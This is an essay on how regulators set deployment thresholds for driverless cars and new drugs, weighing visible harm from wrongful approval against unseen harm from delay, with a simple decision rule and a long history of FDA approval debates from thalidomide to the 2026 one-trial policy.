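# Deployment thresholds for autonomous systems when machine errors are visible and the harm of delay is not

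## Two ways to be wrong about a new system

A deployment threshold is the level of demonstrated safety, or of confidence in that safety, required to release an autonomous system, such as a driverless car on public roads or a program that diagnoses eye disease in clinics. Legislators and regulators set some thresholds, and developers set others for themselves. A threshold that is too low or too high can lead to deaths, but usually people can identify the victims only when it is too low.

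Suppose a driverless car would halve road deaths if it replaced human drivers, mostly because it never drives drunk or falls asleep. Occasionally, though, it misreads a scene that any sober person would have understood and kills someone a human driver would not have killed. If a regulator approves the car, fewer people die, but some of those who do die would have lived under a ban. If the regulator bans it, people keep dying in crashes at the usual rate, and their families have no particular reason to blame the regulator.

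A *wrongful approval* releases a system that does more harm than what it replaces, and a *wrongful withholding* holds back a system that would have done less. Much of the literature calls these "Type I" and "Type II" errors, but writers disagree about which is which. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a hypothesis that is in fact true, so the label's meaning depends on the starting hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a new drug is bad, the Type I error is approving a bad drug. Carpenter and Ting use the term that way in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, as do two critiques of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Drug Evaluations* and *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*. If the hypothesis is that the drug is good, the labels swap. Williams (2018), in *FDA Policies Kill*, uses "Type I error" to mean rejecting or delaying a drug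 that works.

The two mistakes also differ in who can see them. *Visible harm* has identifiable victims and an identifiable cause, while *unseen harm* shows up only in statistics, because nobody can tell which victims the withheld system would have saved. Reporters interview the parents of a child killed by a newly approved drug, but parents whose child would have been cured by a drug still awaiting approval probably never find out. Roads are a little different because the victims of human driving can be identified. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, counts 39,254 deaths on US roads in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026), but nobody can tell which of those people would have lived had a driverless car been on the road instead.

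A machine's mistakes, by contrast, are visible. In January 2026 a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Southern California. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child reportedly had minor injuries. Waymo said its simulation suggested that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. If so, the machine reduced harm, but that conclusion rests on the company's own model of a hypothetical driver, and federal investigators still opened an evaluation.

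Visible harm does not by itself show that an approval was wrongful. A car that halves deaths will still kill identifiable people, in crashes caught on video, for as long as it operates. A car slightly worse than human drivers would produce individual crashes that look much the same, so telling the two cars apart requires comparing their rates of harm.

### The decision rule

Suppose a regulator does not know whether a system is safer than what it would replace. Let *p* be the probability that it is safer, *B* the number of deaths it prevents if it is, and *H* the number it adds if it is not. The *error weight*, *w*, is the number of deaths without the system that count as equal to one death caused by it, and it depends more on values than on facts. A regulator with *w* = 1 counts both kinds of death equally, while one with *w* = 4 would accept nearly four deaths from human driving to avoid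 one caused by the machine.

Withholding leaves things as they stand, so set its value at zero. Releasing brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected weighted cost of (1 − *p*)*wH*. Release is the better choice when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*wH*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *wH*) > *wH*, and so the threshold is

*p\** = *wH* / (*B* + *wH*).

The table gives the confidence a regulator needs for three weights, depending on how the possible gain compares with the possible loss.

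| Error weight | Gain ten times the loss (*B* = 10*H*) | Equal (*B* = *H*) | Loss ten times the gain (*H* = 10*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| *w* = 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| *w* = 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In the top row of the middle column, the system is released at anything better than even odds, because both errors count equally and the stakes are equal. Anyone who finds this unacceptably reckless either holds a *w* above 1, as most people do according to surveys of what they demand from machines, or thinks the stakes are unequal.

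They are often lopsided, and the outer columns matter as much as the weight. *B* and *H* depend partly on what happens after the decision. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* argues that a wrongful approval tends to correct itself, since a bad product leads to injuries, complaints and penalties, while a wrongful withholding produces no such signal and can go on for years. If a regulator can detect and remove a dangerous car early, *H* is small, and the threshold drops even for someone with a heavy error weight. How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm shows. Human drivers average roughly one death in every 84 million miles, so it could take a long time for a car's record to show that it was slightly worse than a human driver.

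The only reasons for caution that belong in *w* are moral ones, such as the view that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death, or that a person should not die from a risk that a company imposed on them. The worry that an early death will set off a backlash and delay better cars for a decade is a prediction about consequences, so it belongs in *H*, where somebody can ask for evidence. Including such predictions in *w* makes the rule harder to argue with than it should be.

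### When nobody doubts that the machine is safer

If the system is certain to be safer, so that *p* = 1, the rule above favours release whatever the value of *w*, because *w* applies only to deaths in the case where the system turns out worse. Many people who weight machine deaths heavily have a stronger rule in mind, in which each death the machine causes counts *w* times even when everybody agrees that the system is safer. This rule compares the machine's performance with people's, so it needs a *human benchmark*, the rate of harm when people do the same task under comparable conditions.

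NHTSA puts the 2024 death rate at 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. This includes everyone who died in a crash, so attributing every death to human drivers is a simplification. At that rate, 1,190 people would die over 100 billion miles, about what Americans drive in eleven days. A machine with half the death rate would cause 595 deaths, saving 595 lives. But at *w* = 4, the 595 deaths it causes count as 2,380, twice the human total, so the machine fails the test. To pass, a machine needs a death rate below 1/*w* of the human rate, which means under about 0.30 per 100 million miles at *w* = 4 and under 0.12 at *w* = 10. At *w* = 4, every system with a rate between 0.30 and 1.19 would fail the test even though it would save lives.

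A milder rule applies the weight only to new victims, the people a human driver would not have killed. This may be closer to what bothers people about the car that halves deaths. If *N* of the 595 are new victims, the machine prevents 595 + *N* deaths and adds *N*. At *w* = 4 it passes as long as 595 + *N* exceeds 4*N*, which allows up to 198 new victims, a third of the total. At *w* = 10 the limit is 66. Nobody can count *N* directly, because someone has to judge what a human driver would have done in each crash. Waymo's simulation of the child's accident shows how much such a judgement depends on a model.

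The benchmark also varies by state and year. In 2024, the rate ranged from 0.59 in Massachusetts to 1.82 in Mississippi. A machine with half the national rate would therefore be no improvement on the average Massachusetts driver, while in Mississippi it would cut deaths by two thirds but still fail at *w* = 4. The national estimate for 2025 is down to 1.10, so the same machine would save 505 lives over 100 billion miles instead of 595.

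### What a safety case contains

A developer often gives the regulator a *safety case*, but rarely a number for *p*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. Offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing later adopted it, also after disasters. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to argue that its methods meet that goal.

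*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) uses, for a related purpose, the example of a robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main station to addresses within an area five miles wide. A safety case for this service would start from the claim that it is acceptably safe under certain operating conditions (streets, hours and weather). An argument would then break that claim into smaller ones, for instance that the developer has found the serious hazards, such as failing to give way to a fire engine, and reduced the risk from each to a tolerable level. Evidence such as track tests, simulations and miles driven would support each smaller claim.

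Developers are most likely to skimp on the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a template for advanced AI models in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning to connect the two. The argument for the robotaxi could have the same gap. A thousand safe passes by a parked fire engine prove little about how the robotaxi will handle one that crosses a red light with its siren on. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that entered an intersection on green and hit a fire truck doing that.

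Monitoring keeps the safety case current after release. Testing will not find every hazard because some are individually very rare, so UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to track performance indicators and feed experience from the road back into the design. Feakins and colleagues want the case maintained from the start of development until the system is retired. The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted on June 24, 2026, also combine a safety case with monitoring in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

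A safety case guarantees little if people treat it as paperwork. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 highlighted how this can happen. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

The bigger limitation of a safety case, when choosing between the two errors, is that it usually covers only whether the system is safe and leaves out the harm of not deploying it. This omission follows almost directly from how safety is defined. Under ISO 26262, a functional safety standard for road vehicles, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, and a hazard is a potential source of harm from the vehicle's own malfunctioning behaviour. By these definitions, a car that is never deployed is safe, however many people die in the cars it would have replaced. Google DeepMind's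 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about far more general systems. Safety is easy to achieve if it is the only goal, because a system that is never built can't harm anyone, but its benefits are lost too.

Some safety cases do compare the machine with people. *Positive risk balance* is the requirement that an automated system cause less harm overall than the human performance it replaces, and Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and its then rival Cruise both made it the main theme of their public safety claims. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN rules likewise require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. These comparisons use human performance as the standard a machine must meet, but they don't count the harm people cause during the months spent waiting for the machine to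 meet it.

Porter and colleagues go further and propose a separate argument about benefits alongside the argument about harms. For the robotaxi, the developer would list who gains, including pedestrians who might be physically safer, and weigh those gains against the remaining risks for each group. Deployment would be acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject it. The document would then at least include prevented deaths. But the developer writes the case, and a developer who wants to sell rides will estimate *B* generously. For example, Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may draw passengers away from public transport, which is much safer than human-driven cars, so a comparison with human drivers alone would overstate the gain. A regulator who considers benefits therefore has to audit those claims as rigorously as the claims about hazards.

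### How safe, how sure, and whose weights

Someone who says that a driverless car "isn't safe enough yet" could mean that its crash rate is too high, that the estimate of that rate is based on too few miles, or that a death caused by a machine should count for more than a death caused by a person. Better engineering can settle the complaint about the crash rate. More miles and better tests can settle the complaint about the evidence without any change to the car, but neither these nor better engineering will persuade someone who gives more weight to deaths caused by machines.

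A demand that the car be "four times as safe as a human driver" could be a margin for error, set by a regulator who counts all deaths equally but distrusts the data, or it could express a moral weight of *w* = 4. The two policies look identical on the day of the decision. They diverge as evidence accumulates, because the margin for error should shrink with every hundred million miles, while the added evidence gives no reason to lower the moral weight.

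It is hard to decide whose weights should count, partly because a new system can change the risk differently for different people. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Of the 1,190 people who die over 100 billion miles, suppose for illustration that 200 are pedestrians. The new system kills 595 people, 400 of them pedestrians, so pedestrian deaths rise by 200 and all other deaths fall by 795. Someone who mostly walks and someone who mostly drives could agree on all these facts and still want opposite decisions, and no single *w* can represent both of them. Koopman and Widen would treat safety as a set of constraints, with total risk as only one of them, and a constraint against shifting danger onto pedestrians would keep this system off the road. That would prevent 200 pedestrian deaths but allow 795 other deaths, so whoever writes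 the constraint is choosing weights, even if the rule never states a value for *w*.

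## Drug approval in the United States and the cost of caution

The longest-running debate about the two errors is over medicines. Companies have needed FDA clearance to sell a new drug in the United States since 1938, and since the early 1970s economists and doctors have tried to count the people who died waiting for drugs to be cleared.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Before 1962 a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. Starting in 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. A former medical director of a drug company testified that the industry sold many of its failures, and with good promotion almost anything could pass for a wonder drug for a while. Kefauver's bill might well have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands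 of babies, mostly in Europe.

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug did what they claimed. The amendments also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people.

Critics point out that proof of efficacy has little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Cohrssen and Miller (2016), in *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, call it ironic that the new rule would not have prevented the tragedy. According to an article in Regulation (2024), the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the birth defects came to light, though people often say the agency had rejected it, and two drug researchers think that even the 1962 law would have let it through. This criticism is fair to the efficacy rule but not to the whole law, because the amendments also tightened the very light supervision under which some American doctors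 had received thalidomide for experimental use.

### Peltzman's estimate

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of the amendments. He first counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. Projected forward, the equation gave 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments.

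Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been worth having. If advertising had fooled doctors and patients before 1962, their demand for new drugs should have fallen as they gained experience with them, and demand for the better-vetted drugs of the later period should have held up better. He estimated demand curves for both periods and compared what buyers were willing to pay with what they paid. The benefits lost on good drugs greatly exceeded the money saved on useless ones, and the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, puts the loss at $300–400 million a year.

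New drugs clearly became scarcer, but Peltzman's estimate of the law's effect depends on a forecast from 15 annual observations. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that slump to market conditions, and his equation predicted a recovery to more than 40 a year. If introductions would not have recovered without the law, it reduced them by about 11 a year instead of 25.

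A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a 54% fall in the ratio, while the equation implies a 66% fall for the later years, so some of the decline may have been international. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the law's effect, however, because British firms also wanted to sell in America and might not develop a drug for Britain alone.

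Peltzman's estimate of the net cost is less reliable than his count of missing drugs. It assumes that experienced buyers judge a drug correctly, so it would miss a harm that looks like ordinary illness. He got the same result when he used expert ratings instead, which eases the worry about placebos more than the worry about hidden harm. He also left safety out of the article and referred readers to a longer study. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a recent restatement of the case against delay, nevertheless credits the 1973 article with finding that the amendments had not measurably improved drug safety.

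McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the article in the same journal. Studies of this kind met an "exceedingly chilly reception" in Washington, according to the Cato Institute's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

### The drug lag

Other critics compared the drugs available in different countries, because a count of new drugs shows little about what patients went without. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, chose Britain, which had similar standards of medicine and its own drug industry. In *Rx* (1979), he reported on nine areas of treatment from 1962 to early 1979. The number of new drugs available only in Britain was three to four times the number available only in America. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived in Britain first. America was the 51st country to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the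 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. American reviews were taking 34 months on average, although the legal limit was six.

According to Wardell, some FDA commissioners responded by denying that a lag existed. Others said it was beneficial, because Americans avoided the side effects of new drugs, or unimportant, because American doctors had adequate substitutes. The argument about substitutes has some merit, since counting drugs gives a marginal improvement the same weight as a cure. Wardell admitted that it was unclear whether the new antidepressants sold only in Britain worked much better than American ones, though some were much safer in an overdose.

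One of Wardell's examples shows how hard it is to know in advance how much harm a delay will do. In 1969 an FDA reviewer stopped the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevents deaths in people who have already had a heart attack. Five years later the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million trial to answer the same question, and Wardell expected the harm from the lost years to be extremely high if the trial confirmed the benefit. In the 1980 results, slightly more patients had died on aspirin than on placebo. Pooled data from many trials later showed that aspirin does help such patients, so Wardell was probably right about the drug, but a single large trial in 1969 might well have missed the benefit.

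### Ten thousand lives a year

Critics of the FDA often say that its delay over beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and weaken its contractions, caused 10,000 American deaths a year. The number goes back at least to one sentence in Wardell's 1979 article. FDA officials had cited practolol, a British beta-blocker with serious side effects, as an example of a danger Americans had avoided through caution. Wardell replied that practolol, "used optimally" in heart attack patients, would save at least 10,000 lives a year. He called this his own estimate and did not show how he reached it.

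Wardell's guess of 10,000 lives seems plausible. UCSF's *Wider Use of Beta-Blockers After Heart Attacks Could Save Thousands of Lives* (2000) gives about 400,000 as the number of Americans each year who survive a heart attack and could take a beta-blocker. In a large American trial of another beta-blocker, propranolol, reported in 1981, 7.2% of treated patients died over about two years, against 9.8% on placebo. Among 400,000 people, that difference of 2.6 percentage points would mean about 10,400 lives saved.

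The calculation only works if nearly every eligible patient takes the drug, and they did not. If half had taken it, the figure would be 5,000. The UCSF projection also estimated the benefit of prescribing beta-blockers more widely in 2000, long after approval. Propranolol had been on sale in America for other heart conditions since the late 1960s, and doctors could legally prescribe it after a heart attack, but they mostly lacked convincing evidence that they should. Multiplying 10,000 by the years of lag therefore overstates the harm from the FDA's delay, perhaps by a lot.

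Practolol's harm looks small beside even the reduced figure. By November 1977 the British authorities had received about 1,620 reports of suspected reactions, including 25 deaths, according to Hansard (1978). America had about four times Britain's population, so a similar rate there would have meant about 100 reported deaths. If doctors reported only one death in ten, the total would be 1,000 deaths over several years, against thousands of lives saved every year, and practolol would pass even at *w* = 10. But other beta-blockers protect the heart without practolol's damage to the eyes and skin, so the FDA could have been right to keep practolol out and still have been too slow to approve the others.

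### Blame or reputation

The usual explanation for why an agency would be too cautious is that officials get blamed for wrongful approvals but get almost no blame for delay. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok says that people who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard".

Much of the direct evidence comes from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes his account that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The account is believable, and the supervisor's fear is probably common in the agency. Still, the FDA approved the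 insulin about five months after the application, so his fear delayed it by only weeks.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, gives a different explanation, most fully in his book *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA is protecting a reputation that is useful to patients. A doctor cannot test a new drug personally and has good reason to distrust the company selling it. Doctors rely on FDA approval because they believe the agency would have refused a bad drug. If the agency approves too many bad drugs, doctors may hesitate to prescribe the good ones as well, and slower use would offset some of the lives saved by faster approval. The long underuse of beta-blockers shows that approval alone does not get a drug to patients.

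Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year if everyone eligible took it, and 60% do. If a loss of trust cuts this to 50%, 1,000 more people will die each year. Nobody could identify those victims either, but their deaths count towards *H*, the harm from a wrongful approval. A defender of the FDA would need evidence that trust responds this way.

Both theories predict that the agency will usually be cautious. They imply different judgments of that caution, and the reputation theory allows for more cases in which the agency hurries, because slowness can also damage its reputation.

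### When delay becomes visible

AIDS patients made the FDA's slowness a public scandal. They were often young, they knew which drugs were in trials, and they organised. In 1988 they and other protesters demonstrated at the agency's headquarters. Cohrssen and Miller recount that Vice President George H. W. Bush arranged for a committee to review approvals of drugs for cancer and AIDS, and that patients told it they would accept greater risks. The committee concluded that people with a life-threatening disease and no alternative were entitled to accept those risks. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a blood test, while the company continues to study whether patients live longer.

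AIDS activists made the deaths from delayed drug approval visible, even though these were statistically as unseen as deaths from any other delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* treats AIDS as a rare exception. That view is plausible for common diseases whose sufferers do not know one another, but less so for diseases whose patients have advocacy groups.

In 1992, Congress made delay visible in another way by letting the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. These later settled at six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the deadlines reversed the usual incentive. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency can quickly lose funding for it, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and emerges over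 years. They found that approvals bunched just before the deadline and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. They suspect that review suffered in its last stage, when the agency settles the label and the plan for managing risks.

Carpenter had published an earlier version of the finding in 2008, and the FDA found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a handful would noticeably change the result. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the 2012 analysis too.

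Even if the effect is real, it is evidence about rushing to meet a deadline more than about speed in general. Carpenter and colleagues allow that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because patients got useful drugs sooner. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* makes the stronger claim that the reforms reduced delay without any increase in the withdrawal rate. A stable withdrawal rate is weak reassurance, though, because some dangerous drugs stay on sale for years.

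### When wrongful approval is hard to see

Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, was one of them. The FDA approved it in 1999, close to a deadline according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

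Hardly any of those patients could know that Vioxx was to blame. Heart attacks are common among people who take painkillers for arthritis, so each case looked ordinary to the doctor who treated it. Thalidomide, by contrast, caused a rare deformity that doctors noticed. Whether people notice a wrongful approval depends largely on whether the harm is otherwise rare. A drug that raises the rate of a common disease by a fifth can kill many people without any single case looking suspicious.

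Wardell attributed deaths to delay, but the use of beta-blockers may also have caused deaths. For years a guideline recommended them to protect the heart during non-cardiac surgery, relying on trials by a researcher whose work was later discredited. Hawkes (2013), in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*, reports an estimate by a group at Imperial College London that following the guideline may have killed up to 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Like the deaths Wardell described, these went unnoticed until someone calculated the number.

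A wrongful approval can take years to correct. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, studied 95 drugs that regulators or companies withdrew because of deaths. In nearly half the cases, more than two years passed between the first report of a death and the withdrawal. An error about a drug on the market is still more likely to be corrected than an error about a drug nobody sells, because patients who take the drug generate data. But somebody has to collect the data and run the comparison.

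### Pausing a vaccine

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. They had found six cases of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot after more than 6.8 million doses, slightly under one per million. When they lifted the pause ten days later, they had counted 15 cases and three deaths after about eight million doses. All 15 patients were women, most of them under 50.

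About 700 Americans were dying of Covid each day, or roughly two per million people. If a million people at average risk waited ten days longer for protection, about 20 of them would die of Covid. The clots had killed about 0.4 people per million doses, so for the average person the delay looks far more dangerous than the vaccine, even at *w* = 10. But two other vaccines supplied most American doses, and many people who missed an appointment could soon get one of those, so the actual harm from the pause was smaller.

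The average also combines groups with very different benefits and risks. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women of 50 and over would prevent 394 Covid deaths and cause one clotting case. For younger women, the same number of doses would prevent six deaths and cause seven clotting cases. Because not every clot is fatal, the vaccine still did more good than harm for younger women, but those who could get a different vaccine had good reason to choose it.

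Critics predicted that the pause would frighten people away from vaccines altogether, while its defenders made Carpenter's argument that people trust a system that reacts to danger. Daily vaccinations began to fall in mid-April, but by then most people who were keen on a vaccine had already had one. KFF, a health research organisation, found late that month that 46% of adults were confident in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, compared with 69% for each of its two rivals. The share who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose slightly from March. This suggests that the damage was limited to one brand, but it doesn't show whether the pause caused that damage or reduced it, because news of the clots would have come out anyway.

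The pause also served to warn doctors that the standard treatment for clots could make this kind worse, and it gave them a reason to look for cases. By the spring of 2022 the CDC had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths after more than 18 million doses, a rate over three times the one that triggered the pause. The FDA then restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take a different one.

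Estimates of the harm caused by delay often leave out the alternatives available in the meantime. William Widen's *Autonomous Vehicles, COVID Vaccines & The Narrative of Exceptions* (JURIST, 2021) discusses a New York Times essay on the months the FDA took to give Pfizer's vaccine full approval. According to the essay, about 1,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid, and the vaccine would probably have prevented 95% of those deaths. But anyone over 12 could already get the vaccine under an emergency authorisation, so full approval could save only people whom it persuaded to get vaccinated or whose employers required vaccination because of it.

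### A different threshold for each disease

If delay kills more people when the disease is worse, a single standard of evidence for every disease looks hard to defend. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the standard should be for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

In one model of drug approval, a company gives *n* patients a new drug and another *n* a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either has a modest benefit or has none and causes side effects. The regulator approves it if the treated group does better by more than some cut-off. Let *α* be the chance that a useless drug clears the cut-off by luck, and *β* the chance that a good drug fails to clear it. A higher cut-off lowers *α* and raises *β*. By convention, *α* is 2.5%, whatever the disease.

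The model looks for the trial size and cut-off that minimise the expected harm to patients. If *N* people have the disease, approving a useless drug costs each of them *c*₁, and rejecting a good one costs each of them *c*₂. The trial has costs of its own. A useless drug harms the *n* patients who take it, and a good drug reaches everyone later because of the time the trial takes. Each extra patient per arm adds a delay cost equal to a fraction *γ* (0.004%) of the total cost of rejecting the drug. If the drug is equally likely to be good or useless, the expected cost is

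½(*Nc*₁*α* + *nc*₁) + ½(*Nc*₂*β* + *nγNc*₂).

The value of *c*₂ depends on the burden of the disease. To calculate it, Montazerhodjat and Lo took the year's deaths from the disease, added the years people lived with disability (each weighted between 0 for full health and 1 for death), and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The result is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same formula gives 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment, which they used as *c*₁ for every drug.

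Once the trial is over, minimising this cost means approving the drug if the probability that it works is above *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), which is the decision rule of the previous section with *w* = 1. The last column of the table gives this threshold, calculated from their severity scores.

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Patients per arm | Optimal *α* | Probability needed to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
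| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

The optimum is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. It is below 2.5% for diabetes, breast cancer and three others, either because treatments already exist or because most patients live with the disease for a long time. The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

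The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the weighting of harms that would make a given trial design optimal. A trial with 1,027 patients per arm and a 2.5% cut-off would detect an effective drug about 81% of the time, which is close to a conventional trial. For pancreatic cancer, that design is optimal only if harm from wrongly approving a drug counts nearly 50 times as much as harm from wrongly withholding one, a weight few people would defend to a dying patient.

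But the 27.9% optimum depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that half of the drugs reaching this stage work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that the optimum rises to 51.2% if 60% work. If only 10% work and the trial stays the same size, their formula gives about 8.5%. The second assumption is that rejecting a good drug does harm equal to the full burden of the disease, as though the drug would cure it, while the trial is designed to detect a rather small benefit. If the drug relieved a tenth of the burden, the optimum would be about 8%. Either of these reductions alone leaves the optimum well above 2.5%, but both together would put it below.

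Tabarrok thinks the model errs in the other direction. It treats the supply of drugs as fixed, although expensive trials discourage companies from developing them, and it ignores what regulators learn after approval. He would also let patients choose, since someone severely disabled by a usually mild disease may want to accept more risk than the average patient. These are good points, but the model also leaves out the trust that Carpenter worries about. If half of candidate drugs work, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under the 27.9% rule would have side effects but no benefit, and doctors would presumably notice.

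### The bar in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has in practice relaxed its standards for diseases with desperate and well-organised patients. The clearest case is Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. In 2016 the agency's outside advisers voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the studies of eteplirsen, a drug for the disease, were not well controlled. Cohrssen and Miller cite the drug as an example of excessive caution, but the FDA approved it that September after a senior official overruled the reviewers.

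Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease from the same company, Sarepta, was approved in a similar way. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 for boys aged four and five, because it made their muscles produce a shortened form of the missing protein. A larger trial then failed to meet its main goal. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled his reviewers and extended approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk. Such decisions prompted a coalition letter, published by the National Center for Health Research, protesting against FDA leaders overruling their own scientists.

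In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after taking Elevidys. That July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, then within days let them resume for boys who could walk. In November it restricted approval to those boys and added its most serious warning. This correction was faster than the one for Vioxx because liver failure in a teenager stands out. It is much harder to see whether the drug keeps boys walking for longer. The correction did not help boys who had already been treated, because a gene therapy cannot be stopped once it has been given.

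The 1962 law uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA had long taken to mean two successful trials, with exceptions. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one good trial plus supporting evidence would now normally be enough for ordinary drugs. Martin Makary was the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad had succeeded Marks. Supporting evidence can include animal studies, results from related drugs or an account of how the drug works in the body.

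Requiring two successful trials instead of one lowers the chance that an inert substance succeeds by luck from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. It also stops more good drugs. If each trial detects a good drug 90% of the time, 10% of good drugs fail when one trial is required, and 19% fail when two are required.

The share of approved drugs that are useless depends on how many of the drugs companies submit actually work. If half of them work, useless drugs make up 2.7% of approvals when one trial is required and less than 0.1% when two are. If one in ten works, the shares are 20% and 0.7%. Prasad and Makary argue in effect that the candidates are better now, because companies understand the biology before they start. They add that a second trial gives no protection if both trials have a poor comparison group or measure the wrong thing. Their argument is reasonable for a drug like imatinib,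 whose effect on a form of leukaemia shows up in national death statistics, but less so for a drug with a small benefit and a mechanism that is only plausible.

For serious diseases, the change is smaller than it looks. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 already relied on one pivotal trial. AJMC expects the change to mainly affect drugs for common diseases, since cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial before. The Bayesian analysis recommends more caution for common diseases. Its optimum for diabetes is 1.3%, so requiring two trials was far too strict, and requiring one is somewhat too lenient unless the supporting evidence makes up the difference.

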